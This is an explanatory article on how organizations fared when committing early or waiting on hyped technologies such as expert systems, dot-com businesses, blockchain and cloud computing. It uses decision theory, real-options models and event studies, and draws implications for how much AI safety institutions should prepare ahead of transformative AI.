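# Preparing early or waiting: how organizations fared with hyped technologies, and what it implies for AI safety institutions

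## What over-preparing means and why outcomes are hard to compare

When a new technology attracts wide attention, an organization can commit money to it early, wait to see how others fare, or take a small stake and watch. Economists and management researchers have studied this choice for decades, mostly in companies deciding whether to buy new kinds of software. Safety institutions (the regulators, public institutes, standards bodies, evaluators and company teams that work to limit harm from AI) now face a version of it. They must decide how much to build before the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Experts disagree about when that will be.

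The practical question is whether organizations did better with earlier technologies by committing early or by waiting. An early adopter is an organization that commits before most of its peers, and a follower is one that adopts after seeing how the early adopters fared. Comparing the two is hard because people mean several different things by "preparing" and because the visible results are an unrepresentative sample of all results.

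### Four much-promoted technologies

Expert systems were programs that used specialists' knowledge for tasks such as diagnosing an infection or checking an order. They stored that knowledge as explicit rules, separate from the software that reasoned with them. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts commercial investment at around $1 billion in 1985, and Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* dates the peak of public discussion to the late 1980s. The systems were unreliable at the limits of their knowledge and expensive to maintain, and the industry that sold them collapsed. The technique survived inside other products, such as Oracle's databases.

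The dot-com boom was a rush to do business over the internet, led by start-ups and the investors who bought their shares. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy share index, fell from a peak of 5,048.62 on March 10, 2000 to 1,114.11 by October 9, 2002, according to the Associated Press's *Nasdaq reaches for dot-com peak* (2013). Goldman Sachs's history of the bubble describes how many start-ups became worthless within months. Online commerce kept growing anyway, and accounted for nearly 18 cents of every US retail dollar in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026).

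A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share, adding entries in linked blocks so that no single party keeps the master copy. It became known through Bitcoin, and companies and governments then tried it for their own records. In 2016, the research firm Gartner placed blockchain at the peak of expectations, as CoinDesk's *Gartner: Blockchain Tech Hits Hype Cycle Peak* reported. Gartner (2019) described most company projects as stuck in experimentation.

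Cloud computing lets an organization rent computing power, storage and software over a network instead of owning the machines. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance) describes it as on-demand access to a shared pool of resources. Gartner (2009) put it at the peak of expectations and called the hype "deafening". It became ordinary infrastructure, but not quickly. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 53 percent of EU businesses bought cloud services in 2025, mostly to host their email.

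Hype means public expectations that exceed what a technology can do at the time. Gartner's placements come from its "hype cycle", a chart dating from 1995 on which a technology climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment" and then slowly recovers. Gartner sells advice to technology buyers, and its analysts place technologies on the chart by judgement rather than measurement. Buyers could not have used the chart to tell which technologies would succeed. In 2009 Gartner expected both cloud computing and virtual worlds to reach the mainstream in less than five years, but virtual worlds never became a normal business tool. In 2016 it expected blockchain to transform industries in five to ten years, and in 2019 it still put most blockchain technologies five to ten years away.

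### Adopters, entrants and preparers

Accounts of these booms tend to group together organizations that were doing different things. Adopters use a technology in their own work, entrants build a business on it, and preparers get ready for its arrival, whether or not they ever use it.

Expert systems show how differently the adopters of a technology and the start-ups selling it can fare. IBM, General Motors and the computer maker Digital Equipment all built systems for internal use. Digital Equipment's XCON translated customers' orders into manufacturing configurations, and the company claimed, according to Communications of the ACM, that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. Start-ups such as Teknowledge, Inference Corporation, Carnegie Group and Intellicorp sold consulting and "shells", which were rule engines without any rules in them. Gathering the knowledge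 was the expensive part of building an expert system, so buyers wanted systems that already contained it. According to Senator, none of the four companies exists today. Whether early commitment to expert systems looks like a mistake therefore depends on whether one judges by the start-ups or by Digital Equipment's figures.

The dot-com years can similarly mislead anyone who judges a technology by how the companies selling it fared. A shopkeeper who saw online retailers fail and concluded in 2002 that people would not buy things over the internet was treating evidence about business plans as evidence about customers.

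The reward for preparing, by contrast, is usually a loss that does not happen. A regulator that trains inspectors for a new kind of machine earns no extra income from it, and neither did a company that repaired its date-handling software before the year 2000. Most of what safety institutions do is preparation in this sense, though some also adopt AI for their own work.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Manager's Guide to IT Innovation Waves* describes analysts, vendors, consultants and conference organizers who make their living from successive new technologies, and notes that few executives want to be left behind once an innovation seems likely to be widely adopted. Enthusiasm from these groups is therefore weak evidence that a technology will pay off for the firm that buys it.

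### Bad decisions and bad results

Over-preparation means spending more on readiness than the information available at the time justified, and under-preparation means spending less. Neither definition depends on what happened afterwards, so spending that turned out to be unneeded was not necessarily a mistake.

Suppose, for illustration, that a public body puts the chance that some technology arrives within ten years at $p = 0.1$. Arrival would cost the body $L = \$50$ million if it were unready, and a program costing $C$ would prevent the whole loss. In the simplest calculation, the program is worth having when $C < pL$, which here means when it costs less than $5 million. A body that spends $2 million on it has prepared sensibly, even though there is a 90% chance that the program won't be needed. If the program costs $8 million, buying it is over-preparation, even if the technology arrives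 and the program prevents the loss. Passing up the $2 million program is under-preparation whether or not the technology arrives.

This calculation leaves out the option value of waiting, the gain from postponing an irreversible decision until better information arrives. It also shows that accusations of over-preparing are usually disputes about the probability a reasonable person should have assigned. Raising $p$ from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the $8 million program pass the test, so two people who agree on every cost can still disagree about whether the program was justified. Information also counts as "available at the time" if an organization could have learned it by asking a few existing users, so not knowing the probability is no excuse in that case.

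*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) gives a cleaner example from medicine. A 55-year-old man has chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 percent of patients die from the operation itself. His physician goes ahead with it. If the figure of 70 applies to patients who survive surgery, the man can expect about 13.8 more years with the operation ($0.92 \times 15$) and 10 without it, and he can also expect less pain. The decision is reasonable, and it is equally reasonable if he dies in surgery. Baron and Hershey quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards: "A decision is therefore a bet". They call it outcome bias when people who already know the odds let the result affect how they judge the decision.

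Applied to a technology, the bet has four possible results:

| | The technology arrives | It does not arrive, or arrives much later |
|---|---|---|
| **Prepared** | Readiness pays off. Looks like foresight. | Spending unneeded in hindsight. Looks like over-preparation. |
| **Did not prepare** | Losses, or a hurried and costly catch-up. Looks like under-preparation. | Money saved. Looks like prudence. |

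The cell labels describe how decisions look. Any cell can include both good and bad decisions, and the $8 million program is in the top row whichever column's outcome occurs.

The columns also overlap more than the table suggests. Expert systems came into use as a component rather than as the replacement for professionals their promoters expected. A technology's column can also depend on when it is judged. MIT Sloan Management Review distinguishes four waves that follow a new technology: attention, adoption, implementation and finally value, which tends to build fastest long after attention has faded. In October 2002, when the Nasdaq was at its low after the dot-com crash, someone could easily have put the internet in the right-hand column. The index did not regain its old peak until mid-2015, according to Financial Advisor's *Tech valuations are back in focus on anniversary of dot-com peak*,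 and by then hardly anyone would have put the internet there.

Baron and Hershey describe two indirect ways in which outcomes can still serve as evidence. If someone judging a decision does not know what the decision maker knew, a bad outcome is some reason to suspect a bad decision. Outcomes also teach something about the odds in later, similar cases, much as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck teaches something about the deck. The second use is the important one for technologies, but it requires the cases to be similar, and expert systems, online shops, distributed ledgers and cloud computing may not be similar enough.

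### Why early and late adopters are hard to compare

Suppose one sets aside single decisions and simply asks which group did better on average. Write $Y_E$ for an organization's result if it commits early and $Y_W$ for the result the same organization would get by waiting. An observer can work out the average of $Y_E$ among those that committed and the average of $Y_W$ among those that waited. The gap between them splits into two parts:

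$$E[Y_E \mid \text{early}] - E[Y_W \mid \text{waited}] = E[Y_E - Y_W \mid \text{early}] + \big(E[Y_W \mid \text{early}] - E[Y_W \mid \text{waited}]\big)$$

The first term on the right is the effect of committing early on the organizations that did so. The bracketed term is the selection effect, the difference that would have existed between the two groups even if everyone had waited.

Cloud computing shows how large such prior differences can be. In Latvia, 83.4 percent of large enterprises paid for cloud services in 2025, compared with 44.1 percent of all enterprises, according to the Central Statistical Bureau of Latvia. Comparing users with non-users there largely means comparing big firms with small ones. The bias does not always favor adopters, however. One company may move first because it has spare cash and good engineers, and another because it is in trouble and desperate, so no standard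 discount will correct for both.

Failures are also hard to find, because unsuccessful companies close or change course (Krakovsky 2004). Krakovsky reports that Jerker Denrell, then an associate professor of organizational behavior at Stanford, liked to tell students that all successful executives brush their teeth. His point was that a trait successes share explains nothing until someone checks whether the failures had it too.

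Leaving failed firms out of a comparison inflates the apparent returns of risky strategies most. Imagine 100 retailers that bet heavily on a new technology and 100 that do not. Half of the bold retailers earn $10 million each, and the other half earn nothing and close. Every cautious retailer earns $5 million. Both groups average $5 million, but a researcher who later samples only the surviving firms will find that the bold ones earned twice as much as the cautious ones. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* concludes more generally that a risky practice unrelated to performance among all firms can look rewarding among the survivors.

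People forget technologies as well as firms. Gartner rated 1,650 technologies and trends in 2009 alone. Most people could name only a handful of them, and the organizations that wisely ignored the rest have left no case studies.

The remaining obstacle is that nobody can observe one term in the formula, $E[Y_W \mid \text{early}]$, the average result that early adopters would have had by waiting. An investor who decides against a share can look up its price a year later, but a company that installed an expert system in 1986 cannot look up how it would have done without one. The problem is worst for preparers, because nothing happens both when they prevent the harm and when the alarm was false.

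Different kinds of evidence address different parts of the comparison problem. Statistical comparisons of early adopters with otherwise similar organizations address selection, as far as the data record how the groups differ. Surveys that return years later to a fixed list of systems count the failures, as do survival counts that begin with every firm that entered and project reviews that include abandoned projects. What would have happened under a different choice can't be observed, so there are only substitutes. A country that spent little can stand in for what would have happened in a country that spent a lot, provided the two faced the same danger. A formal model can work out the results of both choices, but only by assuming how each one goes. Studies across many technologies address the luck involved in any single case, since a rule that looks wise for cloud computing alone may look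 foolish when applied to every technology that was once as heavily promoted.

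## Models of when to invest and when to wait

Most formal models that work out the results of both committing and waiting come from economics and finance. Their central quantity is the option value of waiting. In finance, an option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later at an agreed price. An organization that has not yet invested has a similar right to invest later.

### A worked example

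Suppose a company can buy a new system for 100 units of money. The system has a 0.6 probability of being worth 200 and a 0.4 probability of being worth nothing. The 100 is a sunk cost, meaning the company cannot recover it if it drops the plan. In a year the company will know whether the system works, because other firms' results will be public by then. It discounts future money at 10 percent a year, so it divides next year's amounts by 1.1.

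| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Invest now | $0.6 \times 200 - 100$ | 20 |
| Wait a year, then invest only if the system works | $0.6 \times (200 - 100) / 1.1$ | 54.5 |
| Wait, when lateness cuts the prize to 140 | $0.6 \times (140 - 100) / 1.1$ | 21.8 |
| Run a pilot for 10 now, then invest in a year for the full prize | $54.5 - 10$ | 44.5 |

Investing now has an expected value of 20, so by the ordinary test the company should go ahead, but waiting is worth 34.5 more. The 20 combines a 0.6 chance of gaining 100, worth 60, with a 0.4 chance of losing 100, worth −40. A company that waits avoids the expected loss of 40 but receives the expected gain of 60 a year later, which reduces its present value to 54.5. Waiting lets the company avoid paying for a system that fails, but it does not change the odds that the system works.

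Lateness can use up this advantage. If $V'$ is the prize for a company that enters a year late, waiting matches investing now when

$$\frac{0.6\,(V' - 100)}{1.1} = 20, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V' = 100 + \frac{22}{0.6} \approx 137.$$

A late entrant can therefore lose almost a third of the prize and still do as well as a company that invested immediately. At 140, waiting is only slightly better, and at 130 the company should invest now.

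The pilot corresponds to taking a small stake and watching. Its value of 44.5 assumes that it always gives the right answer, which real pilots don't. If it is right three times in four, the system works and passes with probability 0.45 ($0.6 \times 0.75$), and doesn't work but passes anyway with probability 0.10 ($0.4 \times 0.25$). The company invests only when the system passes, for an expected gain of $0.45 \times 200 - 0.55 \times 100 = 35$ next year. Discounting this and subtracting the cost of the pilot leaves 21.8, the same as the company would get by waiting for the reduced prize of 140. A less accurate pilot would be worse than waiting a year without one.

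The case for waiting is strong in this example because the company can't recover its money if the system fails, and success is uncertain. If the company could resell a failed system at the end of the year, it would need to get back 95 of its 100 for investing now to match waiting for the full prize. With no resale value, investing now would be better if the probability of success were above about 0.92 instead of 0.6.

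### How good the prospects must look

Real companies can wait more than once, so they need a rule for when to stop. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the general rule that a company should undertake an irreversible project only when the cost of deferring it exceeds the expected value of the information gained by waiting. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel) works out when to invest if a project's benefits and costs both change unpredictably over time. Its simulations show that, for quite ordinary parameter values, it may be best to wait until the benefits are twice the costs.

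A simplified version with a constant cost $K$ shows where a factor of two can come from. Let $V$ be the project's current value, $r$ the interest rate, $\sigma$ the yearly volatility of $V$, and $\delta$ the yearly return, as a fraction of $V$, that the firm gives up by not yet having the project. The firm should invest once $V$ reaches

$$V^* = \frac{\beta}{\beta - 1} K, \qquad \text{where } \beta > 1 \text{ solves } \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2 \beta(\beta - 1) + (r - \delta)\beta - r = 0.$$

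With $r$ and $\delta$ both at 4 percent and volatility at 20 percent, $\beta$ is 2 and the firm waits until the project is worth twice its cost. At a volatility of 40 percent, the multiple rises to about 3.7. A firm that passes up a project worth one and a half times its cost may therefore be acting sensibly.

There is some evidence that companies behave roughly as models of irreversible investment predict. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment* (1996) found that greater uncertainty went with lower investment among US manufacturing firms. This does not show that the firms waited for the right length of time.

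For new technologies, the usual starting point is a 1982 model by the economist Richard Jensen, which Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, describes in a survey of the theory. A firm does not know whether a technology is profitable and begins with a probability $g$ that it is. Reports then arrive, each favorable with probability $\theta_1$ if the technology is profitable and $\theta_0$ if it isn't. After $n$ reports, $k$ of them favorable, the firm's probability that the technology is profitable becomes

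$$p = \left[1 + \left(\frac{\theta_0}{\theta_1}\right)^{k} \left(\frac{1-\theta_0}{1-\theta_1}\right)^{n-k} \frac{1-g}{g}\right]^{-1}$$

and the firm adopts when $p$ first reaches a threshold $p^*$. To take invented figures, let $g = 0.5$, $\theta_1 = 0.8$ and $\theta_0 = 0.4$. Two favorable reports raise $p$ to 0.8, and one unfavorable report after that drops it to 0.57. A firm with a threshold of 0.75 would have adopted after the second report, and if the third had come first it would still be waiting.

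A firm that follows this rule can adopt a bad technology after a lucky run of reports, or miss a good one. Hoppe explains that when every report costs money, the firm also needs a lower threshold at which it gives up, and an unlucky start can lead it to reject a good technology permanently. In a later model, Jensen found that firms better able to gather and evaluate information set a stricter standard and tend to adopt later, because they have more to gain by waiting. Late adoption is therefore not in itself a sign of slow or incompetent management.

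### Rivals and lessons from other adopters

The company in the worked example can take as long as it likes to decide. If a rival might take the whole prize during the year, waiting would be better only if the chance of that were below 63 percent.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied two firms deciding when to adopt a technology whose cost falls over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each firm earns 10 a year with the old technology. If only one adopts the new technology, it earns 16 and its rival 7, and if both adopt, each earns 12. Because the cost falls, the ideal date to become the sole adopter is later than the first day. In an earlier model by Jennifer Reinganum, each firm had to fix its date in advance, and the one that went first earned more. Fudenberg and Tirole let the firms react to each other. If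 one plans to adopt on the ideal date, the other does better by adopting slightly earlier, which gives the first a reason to move earlier still. The first adoption ends up so early, and so expensive, that the leader does no better than the follower.

Both firms act rationally in this race, but they lose the gain from being first. Each might have done better if one could have credibly promised to wait. Fudenberg and Tirole also found that if the gain from pre-empting is small enough, both firms can adopt late instead. Their result that the leader and follower end up equally well off need not hold with more than two competitors.

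A firm that adopts a new technology also shows everyone else whether it works. *Second-mover advantage in the strategic adoption of new technology under uncertainty* (Hoppe-Wewetzer, 2000) adds this effect to the two-firm race. The technology is good with probability $p$, which both firms know, and the first adoption reveals whether it is good. Above a critical value of $p$, the firms race as before. Below it, the follower has the advantage because it can copy a success and avoid a failure at no cost, so the first adoption comes later than it would in a race. Oddly, a small drop in $p$ from just above the critical value to just below it makes both firms better off, because it ends the race.

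Firms can also wait too long for someone else to go first. Hoppe describes a model by Marco Mariotti in which every firm prefers the others to move first, and there is a positive probability that nobody ever adopts, even if the technology is good. Each firm has good reason to wait, but if they all do, nobody runs the experiment from which all would learn.

Evidence for these strategic effects is thin. Hoppe's survey found few empirical studies that tested the models directly. One of them, by David Genesove, examined US daily newspapers' adoption of offset presses in the 1960s. In towns where one of two papers had closed, the remaining paper was less likely to adopt, which suggests that competition had sped up adoption. Massoud Karshenas and Paul Stoneman's study of computer-controlled machine tools in Britain found that firm size and price expectations mattered, but found little sign of strategic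 effects. The best-known evidence in favor of following is Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis's study of 50 product markets, which, unusually, counted failed pioneers. Almost half of the pioneers had failed, and late movers did better on average. The study covered firms selling new products, so it applies more to firms entering a market than to companies using a technology in their own work.

### Waiting for a better version

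A company may sensibly wait even when it knows exactly what a technology is worth. Suppose this year's version costs 100 and is worth 130, next year's will cost 100 and be worth 150, and the company can afford only one. Buying now yields 30, and waiting yields $50/1.1 = 45.5$ at a 10% discount rate. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg argued in 1976 that buyers' expectations of such improvements strongly affect their decisions. *On technological expectations* (1983) adds that behavior that looks irrational if one assumes no further change often makes sense given what the buyers expected.

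Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, found support for Rosenberg's argument in data on makers of printed circuit boards that were deciding whether to adopt surface-mount technology, a new manufacturing process. Hoppe reports that uncertainty about how fast the technology would progress discouraged firms from adopting the version on sale. Firms with more skills and knowledge were also less inclined to adopt early, which agrees with Jensen's prediction about firms that are good at gathering information.

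The basic oxygen furnace, a major improvement in steelmaking, dates from 1949, but no major US producer adopted it until 1964. It accounted for 12.2 percent of US steel capacity by 1968 and 80 percent by 1980. Ulrich Doraszelski argued that firms may wait to adopt an invention until it is sufficiently advanced, and that this could explain the delay. The same delay would appear if steelmakers had been slow to act, so it doesn't show whether they were right to wait.

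Rapid progress can thus delay adoption, at least among buyers who expect it. A seller who promises a far better product next year gives customers a good reason not to buy this year's.

### When building takes years

In the models so far, a company gets its system as soon as it decides to invest. But many investments have a lead time, the period between deciding to build a capacity and being able to use it. A long lead time can change the effect of uncertainty.

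Suppose a company needs two years to create a capacity, spending 20 on design in the first year and 80 on construction in the second. After the first year it learns what the capacity will be worth. If it waits until then to start the design, it opens a year late and loses a fifth of the value. If the value is equally likely to be 105 or 85, then ignoring interest, starting the design now has an expected value of $0.5 \times (105-80) + 0.5 \times (85-80) - 20 = -5$. Waiting yields zero, since a late project would be worth at most 84 and cost 100. The company should not start the project.

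Now let the value be either 160 or 30, which has the same average. The company can drop the project if the news is bad, so starting the design now yields $0.5 \times (160-80) - 20 = 20$, while waiting yields $0.5 \times (128-100) = 14$. With greater uncertainty, a project that was not worth doing becomes worth starting immediately. If the capacity were available at once and a year's delay carried no penalty, the same range of values would favor waiting, which would yield 30, over investing now, which would yield −5.

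The result depends on spending in stages. If the company had to pay the full 100 at the start, starting now would be worth −5 and waiting would be worth 14. Majd and Pindyck's *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions* makes the related point that traditional methods are a poor guide to such projects because they treat the pattern of spending as fixed, while companies can usually adjust their spending as information arrives.

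Avner Bar-Ilan and William Strange published the best-known model of investment lags in 1996. *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008) modified it so that its solution could be written out exactly. With a short lag, uncertainty discourages investment, as in the standard theory. With a long enough lag, more uncertainty encourages investment up to a point and discourages it beyond that. The longer the lag, the wider the range over which uncertainty encourages investment.

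*Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) calculates how construction time affects investment by a firm resembling an electric utility, which has to meet unpredictable demand and pays for both idle capacity and shortages. When a plant takes one year to build, more uncertainty leads the firm to start later and build bigger. When it takes eight years, the firm reacts much less to uncertainty, and for plausible values it starts slightly earlier and builds a smaller plant. In these calculations, a long lead time mostly removes the reason to delay, because information that arrives during construction comes too late to help with that plant. For a danger whose arrival date nobody knows, the important probability is therefore the chance that it arrives within the lead time.

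Other assumptions can reverse this result. According to *Implementation lag and the investment decision* (Sarkar and Zhang, 2013), the conventional finding is that longer lags and greater uncertainty both raise the return a firm should demand before investing. In the paper's model, that finding fails only if the firm can recover enough of its spending or the project's growth rate is high enough. Anyone arguing that long lead times justify an early start therefore has to show either that the early stages can be abandoned without losing much money or that being unprepared would cause large losses.

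### Sunk spending and permanent harm

The damage that spending is meant to prevent may be as irreversible as the spending itself. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers development that permanently destroys a natural area. Because a developer can build on a wilderness later but cannot restore it, the prospect of learning more about its value is a reason to go slowly. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis calls the value of the information gained by delay "quasi-option value" and credits the idea to Arrow and Fisher and to Claude Henry, who also published on the effect in 1974.

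Caution means not spending in the case of a wilderness, but spending early in the case of pollution or any other danger that an expensive program could prevent. The risk of irreversible harm is then a reason to act early, while the risk of irreversible spending is a reason to wait. The OECD guidance notes that policy costs can be irreversible too, for example when the money goes to equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet.

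A hypothetical case shows how the two trade off. A public body thinks there is a 0.3 probability that a danger is real, in which case it will cause harm of 200. A program costing 50 would prevent all of the harm if it began today, and in a year the body will know whether the danger is real. The simple test favors acting now, since the expected harm of 60 exceeds the cost of 50. But if the program would work equally well next year, the body can wait and pay only if the danger is real, at an expected cost of $0.3 \times 50 / 1.1 = 13.6$ with a 10% discount rate. Waiting has this advantage because the body could not recover the 50 if it acted now and the danger turned out not to be real.

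Next, suppose that a year's delay makes some amount $D$ of the harm permanent. Waiting now has an expected cost of $0.3 \times (50 + D)/1.1$, which equals the cost of acting now, 50, when $D$ is about 133, or two-thirds of the total harm. If the delay would make more than that permanent, the body should act at once. The cautious choice therefore depends on how much of the harm a year's delay would make permanent.

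The threshold falls a long way if the body can reverse some of its spending. If it could recover 40 of the 50 after a false alarm, by reassigning staff or reselling equipment, the expected cost of acting now would fall to $50 - 0.7 \times 40/1.1 = 24.5$. Acting would then be better whenever delay locked in more than 40 of the harm. A body that faces serious harm from both delay and a mistaken investment may gain more from finding cheaper ways to reverse its decision than from arguing about the probability.

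### Yankee 24 and its debit terminals

Few organizations have publicly applied these calculations to a real technology decision. One exception is Yankee 24, a banking network shared by New England financial institutions, which had to decide when to start offering debit payments at shops' tills. *Justifying Electronic Banking Network Expansion Using Real Option Pricing* (Benaroch and Kauffman, 2000) treated the decision as an option, in which the network could pay to enter the market now or keep the right to enter later. An earlier paper on the same decision, *A Case for Using Real Options Pricing Analysis to Evaluate Information Technology*, describes itself as the first to apply the Black-Scholes model to a real business situation involving information technology.

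Black-Scholes is a formula for pricing the right to buy a share at a set price. Applied to an investment, it takes five inputs: the present value $V$ of the expected revenues, the cost $K$ of entering, the time $T$ for which the company can put off the decision, the interest rate $r$, and the volatility $\sigma$ of the revenues' value. In its basic form the right to invest is worth

$$V N(d_1) - K e^{-rT} N(d_2), \quad d_1 = \frac{\ln(V/K) + (r + \sigma^2/2)T}{\sigma\sqrt{T}}, \quad d_2 = d_1 - \sigma\sqrt{T},$$

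where $N$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Benaroch and Kauffman used a version adjusted for investors who dislike risk, since no market existed in which anyone could trade Yankee 24's option. They got the inputs from structured interviews, which also served to check that the network really could postpone its entry. The analysis let senior managers identify the conditions under which entry would be profitable. It also indicated that traditional methods, which leave out the value of timing, would have led to the wrong recommendation.

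The reliability of the answer depends on the inputs. Take an invented project whose value $V$ and cost $K$ are both 100, so that investing today is worth nothing, with an interest rate of 7 percent and three years in which to decide. The right to wait is worth about 41 if volatility is 50 percent and about 27 if it is 25 percent. If three years of missed sales reduce $V$ to 70, the right to wait is worth about 20 at the higher volatility. An analyst can estimate a share's volatility from past prices, but the figure for a debit service that does not yet exist comes from the judgement of people in the business. When this section calls a decision wrong, it means wrong according to the option analysis.

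### Where the assumptions fail

In Stokey (2016), the key feature of a project is that the opportunity belongs to one investor alone. This roughly fits a company deciding whether to rent cloud servers, because servers will still be available if a competitor rents some first. It is a poor fit for a start-up that wants to be the first to sell a new service. The standard option models therefore suit companies adopting a technology better than companies entering a market.

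The models also assume that useful information arrives while the organization waits. If the company in the worked example learns nothing during a year's delay, waiting yields $20/1.1 = 18.2$, less than the 20 from investing now. A company can learn some things only by trying, such as whether its own engineers will trust a program's advice. In such cases uncertainty can be a reason to start, provided the company can stop cheaply. Reports from other firms help only if those firms resemble the one that is waiting and report failures as readily as successes.

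Waiting is worth 54.5 in the example only because the company reconsiders after a year and acts on what it has learned. An organization that never reconsiders gets nothing. The value of waiting therefore depends on a commitment to look again, which is easy to leave out of an actual plan.

The hardest assumption to defend is that the organization knows the odds. Economists call it Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, when nobody can state them. Delaney shows that combining this uncertainty with a delay between investing and receiving the benefits has important consequences for a project's value and for when to invest. Even when someone can state the odds, a small error in them may matter a great deal. In the version of the example where lateness cuts the prize to 140, waiting beats investing now by 21.8 to 20, but investing now is better if the probability of success is above 0.611 instead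 of 0.6. Hardly anyone could estimate a new technology's prospects that precisely. With the full prize, investing now is better only if the probability is above 0.92, so a rough estimate is enough.

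## Studies across technologies: the rewards of being seen to adopt

The models of investment timing treat an organization as one decision maker that gains if a technology works and loses if it doesn't. In a real company, managers make the decisions, and they may gain from adopting a technology that does nothing for the company. How often this happens affects how much others can learn about a technology from early adopters' decisions.

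### Reputation, pay and performance

In *The Surprising Impact of Fashions in Information Technology* (2010), Ping Wang, an information researcher at the University of Maryland, tested what large companies got from following technology fashions. Wang had found that press coverage of new business technologies tended to rise to a sharp peak and then fall, much as clothing fashions do. The study used 109 companies from the Fortune 500 lists of 1994 to 2003. All had appeared on *Fortune*'s list of America's Most Admired Companies, which supplied a reputation score, and had answered an annual survey about their technology budgets.

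Wang looked at eight technologies that had each been fashionable for a time. Five were e-commerce, data warehouses, knowledge management, groupware (shared software for teams) and customer relationship management, which keeps track of a company's dealings with its customers. The other three were application service providers, which rented out software over a network and were a forerunner of cloud computing; business process reengineering, which meant redesigning work around computers; and enterprise resource planning (ERP), which runs functions such as sales, production and accounts from a single store of data.

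For each company, Wang measured how often its name occurred in articles that also mentioned a technology gaining in popularity, and how much money it budgeted for such technologies. The two measures gave different results:

| | Per 1% more press mentions alongside a fashionable technology | Per $1 million more invested in one |
|---|---|---|
| **Reputation the next year** | 0.52% higher | 0.66 points higher on a scale of 1 to 10 |
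| **Chief executive's salary and bonus the next year** | About 0.27% higher | About $45,000 higher |
| **Company performance** (returns on assets, equity and sales, added together) | No better or worse | Worse the next year, better by the third |

Press mentions improved companies' reputations even when they had not invested in the technology, and investing raised executives' pay regardless of how the company performed. Companies that adopted a technology after its press coverage had peaked gained no reputation. A company that waits for others' results may therefore save money on failed systems, but it is likely to miss the gain in reputation.

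Wang compared companies that invested more than their peers with those that invested less. The study did not sort them into early adopters and followers by date, so its results bear only indirectly on the choice between committing early and waiting.

### How far the study shows cause

Reputation and pay rose in the year after the press mentions and the spending, which makes it less likely that the reputation came first. There could still be a common cause. For example, an ambitious new chief executive might attract journalists, buy new software and pay top managers more, all within two years.

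The performance results are harder to explain by such differences. If companies had bought fashionable systems because they were already thriving, they should have outperformed their peers immediately, yet they did worse at first. However, a company in trouble might buy a new system during a bad spell and then recover, as troubled companies often do anyway, which would also produce a dip followed by a gain. Another weakness is that the third-year figure excludes any company that had collapsed or been taken over by then.

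The sizes of the effects are less trustworthy than their directions. The estimates imply that an extra $10 million of investment would raise a company's reputation by 6.6 on a scale that spans nine points, which is hardly credible for a company with a large technology budget.

### Share prices after a change of name

Share prices can also show whether outsiders reward the appearance of adoption. An event study measures a share's "abnormal return", the amount by which it beats comparable shares around the date of an announcement. A share that rises 20 percent while similar shares rise 5 percent has an abnormal return of 15 percent. This reflects investors' opinion of the news, which may have little to do with what the company later earned.

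*A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, a 2001 paper by Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau, studied companies that took internet-style names during the dot-com boom. According to Rau, in *Name Changes*, the renamed companies' abnormal returns came to about 74 percent over the ten days around the announcement. The jump was similar whether or not a company did much business on the internet, and the researchers found no sign of a later reversal. After the crash of 2000, Rau and colleagues found that companies that dropped "dot.com" from their names gained about 64 percent over sixty days.

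Lamont's *Name changes as a bubble symptom* points out that almost all of the 95 firms in the 2001 paper traded over the counter rather than on a major exchange. Prices of such small companies often move strangely. The firms also changed their names in 1998 and 1999, before the Nasdaq peaked, so a gain that lasted for months could still have disappeared in the crash.

Investors gave some weight to substance. Lee (2001), in *What's in a name.com?*, found that share prices and trading rose after these name changes, and that the reaction was significantly larger when a company announced other strategic moves at the same time. This is consistent with Cooper and colleagues' finding that a company's existing internet business made no difference, because Lee compared what companies did alongside the new name.

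Blockchain produced a similar rush in 2017, but the gains mostly did not last. *Riding the Blockchain Mania*, by Stephanie Cheng, Gus De Franco, Haibo Jiang and Pengkai Lin, examined the 8-K forms on which US public companies report important events. According to the four researchers' 2019 summary on CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Riding the Mania of Blockchain*, they found 736 forms mentioning blockchain, bitcoin or cryptocurrency, and 82 companies with usable data. They classed a company as "Speculative" if its first such form showed neither a track record nor a significant commitment, and as "Existing" if it showed either. Speculative companies made up 77 percent of those that disclosed in the surge after January 2017.

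*Riding the Blockchain Mania* reports that the Speculative companies' shares rose in the seven days around the announcement and lost most of the gain within 30 days. The rise was larger when bitcoin was doing well. Investors hardly reacted to the Existing companies' announcements, probably because they already knew about the plans.

Autore, Clarke and Jiang (2019) found in *Blockchain Speculation or Value Creation?* that when companies announced blockchain investments, their stocks initially jumped by almost 13 percent on average, followed by reversals over the next three months. The jump was larger, with little or no reversal, when the investment was at an advanced stage or was confirmed in later financial statements. CXO Advisory's *Stock Returns Around Blockchain Investment Announcements* gives figures from an earlier draft of the paper, which covered 207 stocks. In the days around the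 announcement, stocks gained 32 percent for advanced investments and 7.3 percent for preliminary ones. About three months later, those gains had shrunk to 18 percent and 0.9 percent.

These results are consistent with the finding that investors ignored Existing companies, because Autore and colleagues dated each announcement from the first public news of the investment, whereas an 8-K form can come out long after investors have heard. The companies whose later accounts confirmed the investment are less useful to anyone deciding at the time, because nobody could have identified them on the day of the announcement.

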